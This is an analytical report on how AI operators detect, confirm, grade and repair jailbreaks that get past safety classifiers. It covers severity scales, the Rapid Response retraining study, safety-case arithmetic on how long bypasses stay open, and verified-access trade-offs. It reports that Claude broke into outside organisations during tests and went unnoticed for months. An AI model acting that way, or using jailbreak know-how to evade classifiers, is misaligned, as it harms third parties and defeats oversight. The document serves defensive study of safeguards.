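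Companies that share data can find clusters too small for any one of them to notice. Suppose an attacker runs 60 accounts on each of four services, and each service ignores groups of fewer than 200. None would investigate alone, but together they would see 240 accounts. To be combined, the groups must share a detail that the companies can compare, such as a payment card or a server. Companies can exchange scrambled codes derived from such details to learn which ones match without handing over their full customer lists. This protects privacy only partly, because someone who guesses the original detail can often check the guess against the code.

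Simple identifiers also go out of date quickly. After Anthropic closed the accounts behind the virology platform in May 2026 and shared its findings, the operator returned within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. A description of behaviour, such as the fixed format of a batch of requests, should last longer than an address but is more likely to match innocent people.

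Companies that share signals can also spread each other's errors. If one company wrongly lists a small business as part of a fraud network, four others may close its accounts without checking their own evidence, and the owner won't know where to appeal. A company that receives a tip should use it to decide where to look, then confirm the misuse in its own records, as Anthropic says it did in Kenya. The sender should also pass on corrections, because if it clears an account after an appeal, it may be the only company that knows the tip was wrong.

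## Confirming a bypass, grading it and repairing the classifier

Any signal described so far can mislead an operator on its own. Scores gather just below the threshold when honest users rephrase their requests, reports rise after a news story, and accounts that share a school's network form a cluster. Operators therefore combine signals to decide whether a bypass is likely enough to investigate, and then try to reproduce it.

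### Combining weak signals

Operators can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a bypass is in use from several signals. They start with a prior, the probability before any new evidence, and express it as odds. Each signal has a likelihood ratio, which is how often the signal appears when a bypass is in use divided by how often it appears when none is.

odds afterwards = prior odds × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

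Suppose, with invented figures, that the prior probability of a bypass in a given week is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. Classifier scores then start to cluster just below the threshold, which happens in 60% of weeks with a bypass and 6% of weeks without one, a likelihood ratio of 10. User reports also rise, which happens in 50% of weeks with a bypass and 10% of weeks without one, a ratio of 5. If the two signals are independent, multiplying the prior odds by both ratios gives odds of 50 to 49, or a probability of about 50%.

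Before multiplying, an operator should ask whether something other than a bypass could have produced both signals. Suppose a popular video dares viewers to get a rude joke past the classifier. Thousands of people reword blocked jokes, which crowds the scores, and some of them also send in reports. Once the operator knows about the crowding, the reports add no further evidence of a bypass, so the two signals together multiply the odds by only 10. The odds of a bypass are then 10 to 49, a probability of about 17%.

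Quality review can supply a much stronger signal, but it requires a lot of reading. In the earlier example, reviewers who read 250,000 conversations would raise an alarm 87% of the time with a bypass and 1.4% of the time without one. An alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 62, which is enough on its own to raise a 2% prior probability of a bypass to 56%. If the reviewers raise no alarm, the probability falls to about 0.3%.

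None of these inputs is precise. An operator can estimate the prior from the share of past weeks in which it later found a bypass in use, but that leaves out the bypasses it never found. With a prior of 4% instead of 2%, the two independent signals would give a 68% probability of a bypass. The estimate is still good enough to set priorities. Replaying a few conversations takes about an hour, so it is worth doing at a probability of 17%. Retraining the classifier affects every user, so it should wait for confirmation.

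### Reproducing the bypass

To confirm a suspected bypass, the operator replays the stored conversations through the version of the classifier that was running at the time. The operator should score the original request and the original answer, rather than generating a new one, because a language model may answer differently on each run.

| Result of the replay | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The old version allows the conversation again | The classifier missed it |
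| The old version blocks it | The classifier wasn't running, or received only part of the conversation |
| The old version allows it and the current one blocks it | A later update has already closed the hole |
| The old version also allows the same request in plain words | An ordinary miss, since the disguise made no difference |

The plain-words test matters most for identifying evasion. If the classifier blocks the plain request but allows the disguised one, the disguise got it through. Sometimes the operator also needs to know whether the model still gives a harmful answer to the disguised request, and one attempt isn't enough to tell. If the bypass works one time in ten, the operator needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

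The operator then applies the same disguise to other forbidden requests to learn whether the bypass is narrow or universal. If it tests only 20 requests and 16 get through, the true success rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%, so the operator can't tell whether the bypass meets FAR.AI's cut-off of three quarters.

A bypass may also be one of many related ones. According to the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the expert-guided ones were universal jailbreaks. An operator that found one of those 448 and repaired only that one would still be exposed to the rest. Operators should break the confirmed bypass into its components, test which ones make it succeed, and try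 them in new combinations.

### Finding earlier uses

Once the operator can recognise the bypass, it searches stored traffic for other people who used it. An operator that handles ten million conversations a day and stores them for 30 days has 300 million to search. If the search wrongly matches one harmless conversation in 100,000, it returns about 3,000 false matches, which take about 100 hours to read. From the real matches, the operator learns how many accounts used the bypass, what their users asked for and what they received.

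The bypass was first used no later than the date of the earliest match. If that match falls on the first day of the stored period, the bypass is probably older than the records. Partial storage also makes the bypass look newer than it is. When an operator keeps a random 1% of conversations, an average of 99 uses go unrecorded before the first recorded one, which is a delay of about ten days at ten uses a day.

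Operators can find the earliest date a bypass could have worked by replaying the conversations through old versions of the classifier. If the version deployed on 3 March blocks them and the version deployed on 20 March allows them, the bypass can't have worked in that form before 20 March, and the 20 March update made it possible.

### Grading what was found

An operator with several confirmed bypasses must decide which to repair first, and may have to explain that decision to a government. The two can disagree badly, as Anthropic and the Commerce Department did over Fable 5. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

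In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with partner companies. The scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The grader scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional level.

| Axis | Scores low when | Scores high when |
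|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Anyone can look it up |

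Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models, so a jailbreak can help expert hackers a great deal and still be hard to operate. Capability gain is lower if the model produces many candidate attacks and the attacker needs expertise to tell which ones work.

Graders may raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: a single output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, is dangerous enough by itself; no repair is likely soon; or the jailbreak is worse when combined with another open one.

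The draft measures capability gain against the tools that exist on the day of grading. Its example is Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have received a serious grade. The same result today is graded CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw. This doesn't conflict with the rule against lowering a grade, because that rule applies within one assessment and these assessments are years apart.

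That rule gives less protection than it appears to. A zero for capability gain ends the scoring at CJS-0, however broad or easy the jailbreak is, so most of the argument will be about whether the gain is really zero. The company whose model is being graded has an interest in how that is decided. A low score for discoverability also assumes that nobody else has found the same method, which an operator rarely knows.

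### Critics and later versions

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The newsletter cites research that found companies choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone did no better than chance. A severity score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. A separate system that predicts whether a flaw will be exploited within 30 days let organisations cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work.

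The same article objects that Anthropic's draft ignores where the model is deployed. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot can do much less damage than a jailbroken agent with access to a company's live systems. According to Kumari, Microsoft takes a similar view and would judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the technique.

Resilient Cyber also argues that the companies being graded shouldn't own the scale, and suggests a rival system from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards. Resilient Cyber's writer is a founding member of the OWASP project, but the point about ownership is still sound.

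Operators are better placed than most software vendors to answer the objection about exploitation, because they can search their own traffic for uses of a bypass. A medium-severity bypass that attackers used 400 times yesterday may deserve attention before a high-severity one that only a bounty hunter is known to have found.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic co-founded, published version 1.0 of a framework that closely resembles Anthropic's draft. As Tom's Hardware describes it, the framework scores four similar components from zero to three and combines them into a rating from low to critical. The score for capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other three, and a jailbreak scores three on it if the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. The forum adds that a jailbreak rated zero still needs attention through ordinary security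 practice. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

Both systems use a moving baseline. The forum's baseline includes other language models with weaker safeguards, so a bypass on a well-guarded model may receive a low grade because a competitor guards a similar model badly. That grade accurately reflects the added danger, since the attacker could use the competitor's model instead. But if every operator reasoned this way, none would have a strong reason to repair a bypass that worked on all their models.

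0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a scale on which working everywhere raises the score:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × fidelity)

The first three terms are the shares of tested vendors, models and subjects on which the method works, and fidelity is the quality of the output. In 0DIN's example, a method that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95 out of 10. This grade suits a researcher comparing methods, but an operator would learn more from the forum's framework about how much harm a bypass adds on its own service.

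### Repair from a few examples

Adding only the confirmed bypass to the training data may teach the classifier to recognise just that wording. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to block the whole attack method after seeing it once or a few times. Anthropic employed some of the researchers and partly funded the work.

The researchers simulated attackers with six known jailbreaking methods. They ran each method on 100 harmful requests to get the examples that the operator would observe, and on another 100 to test the repair. They then altered each method, as an attacker might after being blocked, and ran the altered version on 100 more.

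For each method, a language model received an observed example, summarised its strategy and wrote new attacks in the same style for other harmful requests. The researchers, who call this proliferation, generated 1,000 variants per method. They used these variants and harmless queries in five kinds of repair on systems built around GPT-4o and two smaller open models.

| Repair | How it works | Result |
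|---|---|---|
| Retraining the input classifier | Learns from the variants and harmless queries | Best on both original and altered attacks |
| Text patterns | A model writes search patterns that match the attacks | Strong on original attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
| Simple classifier on embeddings | Separates attacks from harmless queries by similarity of meaning | Also much weaker on altered attacks |
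| Examples in the classifier's instructions | Shows the classifier the five most similar attacks | Held up better on altered attacks than text patterns did |
| Added instructions | Appends protective text to each user's request | Gained little from more variants |

With one observed example per attack method, retraining reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on the original attacks and 93.6% on the altered ones. When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier on repeated copies of the observed examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded across the two test sets, compared with about 1.3% when they used 1,000 model-written variants per method. Using a stronger model to write the variants helped less. The success rate was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest.

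Retraining also raised refusals of harmless queries less than the other repairs did. The researchers had set the retrained classifier's threshold to match the original refusal rate, and they suggest that part of the result came from the classifier adapting to the test's set of queries.

These figures are out of date because the models and most of the attacks are from 2024 or earlier. The experiment also assumed that the operator can recognise every successful attack soon after it happens, which is the hard part in practice. The simulated attackers altered their methods in ways the researchers had chosen beforehand, without seeing the repaired classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that someone who knew how an operator generates its variants might design attacks to exploit that process.

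### Anthropic's test on later attacks

In May 2025, Anthropic reported a test of the same approach on human-written attacks. It split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming in half by date, generated variants of the earlier attacks and retrained a classifier on them. Retraining cut the success rate of attacks in the later half from 11% to 0.53%.

Splitting by date is a fairer test than splitting at random, because it keeps near-copies written on the same afternoon from appearing in both halves. But the later attacks were still written against the old classifier, so the test shows that the repair covers methods red-teamers were about to try anyway. Attackers who adapt to the repaired classifier would probably succeed more than 0.53% of the time.

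Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. Anthropic expected many such adjustments to take one to ten days. For attacks that expose a more basic weakness, it allowed weeks or months to develop a new kind of defence. Its response depends on whether the jailbreak is public, how universal it is, how good the resulting answers are, what resources building the repair would require, and how much the repair would inconvenience honest users.

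The retrained classifier also blocked more harmless material. On the biology questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought adding harmless advanced biology to the training data would probably correct this. It makes sense to include similar harmless examples in any repair. If attackers hid their requests inside translation tasks and the operator trained only on those attacks, the classifier might learn to block translation.

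Operators don't appear to have published a comparable before-and-after test in 2026. The best-documented repair is the one for Fable 5. Resilient Cyber reports that CAISI verified Anthropic's figure of more than 99% for the reported technique. Because that figure covers only one technique, it can't be compared directly with a test on thousands of later attacks.

### Checks before and after deployment

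The operator first needs to confirm that the repaired classifier catches attacks it wasn't trained on. A different model or a red team should write these test variants, because variants from the model that wrote the training variants make the test too easy. If the classifier catches 300 such variants and misses none, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of variants of that kind would get past it. The operator should also rerun every bypass it has repaired before, because retraining can make an old bypass work again. After deployment, it should send a few of the variants through every route into the service.

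Before letting the new classifier block anything, the operator can run it in shadow mode on current traffic to measure how often it would block harmless users. In the running example, a bypass had cut recall from 90% to 60%, which added 300 misses a day. If the repair restores recall but increases false alarms by a fifth, as Anthropic's did on GPQA, the service blocks 1,000 more harmless conversations a day, or more than three for each extra case of misuse it stops. Blocking that many is easy to justify if the misuse involves weapons, but not if it is spam.

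An average false-positive rate can hide much higher rates for a few groups. The writer at Resilient Cyber was using Fable 5 to find research papers on jailbreaks when its classifier switched him to an older model. Three months later, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledged that the safeguards on its general models block most cybersecurity work, and that the company was still trying to reduce false positives for secure coding. Anthropic now offers vetted security professionals three levels of access with less blocking. This helps the people admitted to the program, but an ordinary programmer with a security question still depends on the classifier being accurate.

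Flags should rise when a repair goes live, because the classifier catches attempts it used to miss. If they don't, attackers may have stopped before the update, or the update may not be running everywhere. If flags later fall, attackers may have given up or found another bypass.

After a repair, however, the operator now has a list of accounts that used the old bypass. Suppose the search of past traffic found 120 of them, and each has had 20 conversations since the repair. The review team in the earlier example could read those 2,400 conversations in about a day, and misuse should be far more common in them than in a random sample. The most informative accounts are those with a run of blocked requests straight after the update, followed by requests that pass.

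If all 120 accounts become inactive, the operator can check new registrations for the same payment details, connections and habits. It should also keep watching for several weeks, because an attacker may need 30 hours of work to find a new bypass.

### Repairing the classifier or banning the users

Banning accounts is quicker than retraining a classifier and doesn't affect honest users if the operator has identified the right accounts. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that its automated safeguards and investigators had found violating its rules on cyber misuse. The figure doesn't show how many of those accounts had evaded a classifier.

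Banning accounts doesn't stop other people from using the bypass. Suppose 40 accounts use a method from a public forum, and five new accounts pick it up each day. If the operator only bans those 40, another 40 will be using the method after eight days. Banned users can also return under new identities, as the person running the virology platform did within days. Repairing the classifier blocks the method for both old and new accounts, but it leaves the 40 original users with working accounts and a reason to look for another method.

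Repairing the classifier matters more than banning accounts when a bypass is public, but bans matter more when one determined group has several methods, because the group will switch to another as soon as the operator closes the first. Either way, the operator should save the conversations and finish searching past traffic before acting, since a wave of bans or blocks prompts attackers to change what they do.

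Some bypasses need a new kind of defence that takes months to build, so the operator needs temporary measures. Bans can remove the heaviest users of the bypass. Text patterns can stop exact copies of the attack, although Peng and colleagues' results suggest that they will fail against altered versions. The operator can also lower the classifier's threshold for the affected subject, but the classifier will then wrongly flag more questions from honest users.

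## Whether detection and repair can make up for a classifier that can be beaten

Davies and his team at the UK AI Security Institute eventually broke the safeguards of every frontier system they tested. Operators release such systems anyway, partly because they expect to notice a bypass and close it before anyone can use it to do serious harm. If they are right, a classifier that can be beaten can still be safe enough.

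The strongest public statement of this argument is in the safeguards report that Anthropic published in May 2025, when it introduced its classifiers against biological weapons. The argument has four premises:

1. Serious harm takes many exchanges with the model over weeks or months.
2. The operator learns of a bypass before anyone has used it for that long.
3. The operator can repair the classifier quickly.
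4. Each repair also stops related bypasses, so new ones become harder to find.

If all four hold, attackers keep losing access partway through a project and have to find another bypass each time. The argument fails if one answer is all an attacker needs, if nobody notices the bypass, or if attackers find a new one as soon as the operator closes the old one.

Anthropic didn't try to calculate the remaining risk. It wrote that nobody could yet confidently estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and it interpreted its own standard as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely routes to a weapon.

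### The argument as a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, takes the idea from a British defence standard and describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that its model isn't capable enough to help someone cause a given harm. If the model is capable enough, the developer has to argue that its safeguards stop people from using that ability.

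Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work out an argument about safeguards for a hypothetical developer. Three of the six researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. Their developer has to show that the model keeps expected harm below a chosen threshold, where

yearly risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

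An attempt means more than two weeks of work by a novice with less than $30,000 to spend. The chance of success depends on how long the novice keeps going and how much the model helps. To measure what the safeguards add, the developer pays a red team to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long each answer takes. It then adds this time to the time the project would take with an unguarded model:

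time with safeguards = requests / requests per day + time spent evading safeguards

Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice needs 60 answers and can use three a day. The project takes 20 days with an unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards adds a day of work for each answer, the project takes 80 days. Of ten people who try each year, perhaps five would persist for 20 days but only one for 80, so the safeguards cut the number who get all the answers from five to one. A universal jailbreak removes most of the added time, so the number rises back towards five.

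Risk takes a while to rise after a jailbreak appears, because people need time to use the answers. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears, and the risk took three months to cross the threshold. The developer in their scenario promises to improve the safeguards or restrict access within one month of noticing the danger, which leaves about two months for detection.

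These periods are illustrative. Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and they chose the one-month limit arbitrarily. They also assume in their simulation that a new jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try, which seems optimistic if somebody posts it on a popular forum.

Two failures at Anthropic went unnoticed for more than two months, although neither was a bypass. One was the gap in classifier coverage on the contractor platforms, which lasted eleven months. In the other, Claude broke into outside organisations during tests, and the earliest incident, in April 2026, went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office argues that the company's own systems might never have caught the incidents.

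The contractor gap is also relevant to another claim in the safety case, that the safeguards will stay in place. Clymer and colleagues support this claim by citing the developer's own procedures and observing that no outsider seems likely to remove the safeguards. At Anthropic, a misapplied internal setting switched them off with no attacker involved.

### How much of the time a bypass is open

For an operator that faces a series of bypasses, the important quantity is the share of time during which at least one works. If bypasses don't overlap, this is roughly

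share of time = (time to detection + repair time) / interval between new bypasses

If attackers find a new bypass every 30 days and each takes three days to repair once detected, detection in two days leaves a working bypass available for 5 of every 30 days, or 17% of the time. If detection takes 20 days, that rises to 23 of every 30 days, or 77%.

| | Detection in 2 days | Detection in 20 days |
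|---|---|---|
| New bypass every 30 days, 3-day repair | 17% | 77% |
| New bypass every 30 days, 14-day repair | 53% | More than one open on average |
| New bypass every 60 days, 3-day repair | 8% | 38% |

If bypasses appear at random times, some will overlap and leave longer gaps elsewhere. The share of time with at least one bypass open is then 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x is the ratio above. This lowers 77% to 54% and 17% to 15%.

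In May 2025 Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is at most 10% to 20% of the time. If a new public jailbreak appeared every 30 days, detection and repair together could take only three to six days. Anthropic also said that quick repairs would often take one to ten days. If a repair took ten days, the estimate would hold, even with instant detection, only if new public jailbreaks appeared no more than once every 50 to 100 days. The estimate therefore depends on such jailbreaks being rare as well as on fast repair.

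The February 2026 risk report gives the estimate some support. Anthropic wrote that it was aware of no public universal jailbreak since it introduced the classifiers in May 2025, which is better than it had predicted. But it counts a jailbreak as public only if people can readily find it with an internet search for terms like "jailbreak". Bounty participants and outside red-teamers had found private universal jailbreaks, and these took longer to fix than Anthropic had hoped. The report gives no repair times, and Anthropic was still fixing the most recent jailbreak.

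The threat-intelligence firms that Anthropic hires had found no universal jailbreaks in private forums or markets. Anthropic acknowledged that this could mean that there were none or that the firms had failed to get into the places where people trade them.

The August 2026 report weakens the estimate in two ways. According to thezvi, it indicates that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. It also discloses the eleven-month contractor gap, which a count of public jailbreaks leaves out even though Anthropic considers missing classifiers worse than an available universal jailbreak.

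### When one answer is enough

Anthropic based its assumption about long projects on advice from experts, including the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity group SecureBio. Frequent interruptions delay an attacker who needs sustained help. Suppose a project needs 40 days of access and a new bypass opens every 30 days. If each bypass stays open for five days, the attacker needs eight bypasses and about 215 days. If each stays open for 23 days, the attacker needs only two bypasses and 47 days.

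Anthropic admits that a novice might instead get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. thezvi considers this more likely than the company does, because a person may be missing only one piece of knowledge, which a single exchange could supply. Anthropic replies that people who spend months on a project gain far more from repeated advice, that its classifiers also block brief requests, and that most jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. This is a good reply for novices, who can't know in advance which problems they will run into, but it is weaker for a trained biologist who is stuck on one step.

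In cyber operations, one answer can contain a working exploit, and one automated run can carry out much of an attack. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* says that attackers who adopt AI can work faster and hit more targets with fewer resources. Clymer and colleagues concede that the developer they describe probably couldn't respond quickly enough to such harms, and leave the problem for future work.

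Detection and repair can still limit the number of victims. If a bypass enables ten intrusions a day, closing it after five days limits the total to 50, compared with 230 if it takes 23 days. Limiting the number of intrusions may be acceptable if victims can recover from most of them, but it provides much weaker assurance than stopping attacks before they happen. Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of the main threats in its risk reports. thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks alone aren't catastrophic enough, but finds the omission odd.

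An operator can block some requests and monitor others. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into ones to allow, monitor or block. Monitoring suits activities that become harmful only when repeated many times. When a single answer can cause the harm, the operator has to rely on blocking.

### Bypasses that nobody finds

An operator may never learn of a bypass that an attacker keeps private. In 2025 Anthropic thought it unlikely that an attacker would find a universal jailbreak well before bounty hunters, red-teamers and people who post jailbreaks online. It has since raised its top bounty to $45,000, and more than 100 people a month take part. By February 2026, however, it called discovery by a lone attacker "plausible". It was reassured instead that extensive testing had found few universal jailbreaks and that most of them badly degraded the model's answers.

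The UK institute's success weakens the argument that the wider community will find jailbreaks first. If one government team finds jailbreaks that more than 100 bounty hunters miss, other skilled teams might too. But the institute's testers are unusually capable attackers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes universal jailbreaks that the British and American government testers tailored to the company's defences. A novice is unlikely to match that work but might buy a jailbreak from someone who can.

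The larger bounty should make such a sale less attractive. The novice in the safety case has less than $30,000, so a finder who earns the full $45,000 gets more than the novice could pay. But many reports won't earn the maximum, and a seller can have several customers. The hypothetical developer in the safety case therefore also buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever a novice could afford them. This closes some private bypasses, but it may also encourage people to produce more for sale.

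Undetected bypasses also distort the operator's estimate of its speed, because the operator can measure time to detection only for the bypasses it finds. Suppose attackers use ten bypasses in a year. The operator finds eight of them after an average of ten days and repairs each in three more days. The other two are still open at the end of the year and have worked for an average of 200 days.

The average time to detection in the operator's records is ten days. With undetected bypasses included, the average is already 48 days and still rising. The operator would calculate from its records that a bypass was open about 28% of the time, but at least one was open for more than half the year.

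Recent figures are even more misleading. A bypass that attackers first used last week can appear in the records only if the operator found it within a week, so detection always looks fast in the latest months. Waiting several months before averaging reduces this error, but not the error from bypasses that are still undiscovered. Because storage is limited, operators also can't tell when some old bypasses were first used.

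An operator can measure detection more fairly by giving a red team a working bypass to use through ordinary-looking accounts, without telling the monitoring staff. Because the operator knows when each test began, it can count the tests that nobody finds. If the staff find seven of ten tests within 30 days, the operator should report 70% detection within 30 days, not the average detection time for those seven.

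Planted bypasses probably resemble methods the operator already understands, so the test may still overstate how quickly the operator would detect a real one. Even so, it would give a better estimate of that speed than records of past successes. The same exercise can test the response, and Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise responding to new attacks before they release a model.

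### Slow repairs and quick replacements

The February report is the best evidence against assuming repairs are quick, because it describes repairs of jailbreaks people had found, whereas the earlier estimates came mostly from tests. The repair for Fable 5 also took about two weeks, even though the model was offline and Anthropic had strong reason to hurry. If a new bypass appears every 30 days and takes two days to detect and 14 to repair, a bypass is open 53% of the time.

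The operator can act before a repair is finished. In its 2024 plan, Anthropic said that it could strengthen the model's instructions if it couldn't repair a bypass at once. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe can also restrict access. Restricting access would stop the bypass even if nobody knew how to repair it, but it might also cut off every honest customer. Because the operator loses money while its model is unavailable, it will be tempted to wait another week for the repair. Setting a deadline before release makes such delays harder to justify.

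Some evidence suggests that repairs carry over to related attacks. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, retraining stopped most altered versions of known methods, and Anthropic reports that many of the jailbreaks it has found exploit overlapping weaknesses. If each repair also closed half of the bypasses that people would otherwise find next, the average time between new bypasses would grow from 30 days to 60. With quick detection, a bypass would then be open 8% of the time instead of 17%.

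But attackers react to repairs. Suppose a skilled attacker starts looking for a replacement as soon as a repair goes live. The interval between bypasses then depends on how long the search takes:

share of time = (detection + repair) / (detection + repair + search)

In Anthropic's public challenge, the few people who got past the classifiers on every question needed at least 33 hours, or about four working days. If detection took two days and repair took three, an attacker who needed four days to find each new bypass would have a working one 56% of the time. That would rise to 83% if the attacker needed only one day.

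Automation can help attackers find a new jailbreak faster. Government testers working with Anthropic built a system that improves attacks step by step, and it turned a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. A repair that blocks the original method may therefore give little protection if an attacker can use a similar system to produce a new one.

A counterargument is that few people have the skill to keep finding new jailbreaks, and real attackers risk losing their accounts each time they search for one. Repairs probably make public jailbreaks unreliable, which matters most for stopping novices who depend on other people's methods. Repairs offer much less protection against a skilled group that keeps its methods secret.

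### How outside evaluators treat monitoring

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute don't treat an operator's promise to watch for attacks as sufficient evidence of safety. In a safety case they helped write, the developer has to keep paying people to attack the safeguards after release, because tests before release can't cover everything that a much larger group of users will try.

The developer must also show that its tests are at least as hard on the safeguards as real attackers would be. For example, red-teamers should have the same tools as a novice. They should also own no shares in the company, since shareholders might gain from finding nothing. Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, with a red team that tries to get around identity checks. They say this kind of safety case is hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm.

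These conditions require more evidence than operators have published so far. Anthropic has reported bounties, red-teaming and outside tests, but no measured time to detection that includes missed bypasses. Clymer and colleagues describe how an operator could make the argument, but they report no results from a real service, so their paper doesn't show that any operator has succeeded.

### Alternatives and their costs

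A stronger classifier lengthens the interval between bypasses. Cunningham and colleagues found 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt with an exchange classifier than with separate input and output classifiers. If the interval grew by the same factor, from 30 days to 66, and operators took 20 days to detect each bypass and three to repair it, a bypass would be open 35% of the time instead of 77%. The real effect could be smaller, since attackers may respond with more attempts. The stronger classifier also needs more computing, although the team later reduced the amount with a two-stage design.

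A wider safety margin makes attackers disguise their requests more heavily but also blocks more legitimate work. In its February report, Anthropic considered extending its classifiers to research that might help experts create novel biological weapons. It doubted that it could make the risk very low without blocking so much useful biology research that society would be worse off.

Verified access lets an operator keep strict safeguards for the public while serving people with a legitimate need. By February 2026, Anthropic had allowed one large life-sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its biology classifiers, and a few hundred other people also had exemptions. Anthropic was willing to serve government users on secret networks without the classifiers because those users had already passed security checks.

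Checking identities takes time and can exclude capable researchers who don't belong to a recognised institution. Every exemption also creates an account that an attacker can use without a jailbreak. In November 2025 Anthropic stopped exempting whole organisations and began approving only the employees who need access. This leaves fewer exempt accounts to steal, but the company expects to grant more exemptions over time. It considers their misuse unlikely, "though not implausible".

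Identity checks could also make bans more effective for ordinary users. A ban adds almost nothing to the time a project takes if the banned person can open another account in five minutes, but if getting a new identity takes a week, five bans add five weeks. Honest users lose some privacy under these checks, and people without suitable documents may lose access altogether.

An operator can also keep dangerous capabilities out of the model. Anthropic has removed some dangerous material from its training data, which it says somewhat reduced its models' performance in biology tests. A jailbreak can't extract knowledge that the model lacks. However, much of this knowledge is useful for medicine as well as weapons. Clymer and colleagues also note that researchers have got around current methods for removing knowledge from a trained model. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated attacker who stole a model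 could plausibly use further training to restore the missing knowledge.

The most complete way to withhold a model is not to release it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has no plans to release a model it calls Model 2, which thezvi describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. thezvi suggests the reasons could include danger, specialisation for internal work and a wish not to help competitors. Keeping a model internal protects it from public jailbreaks, but customers lose its benefits and the company still has to monitor its own staff, contractors and automated agents.
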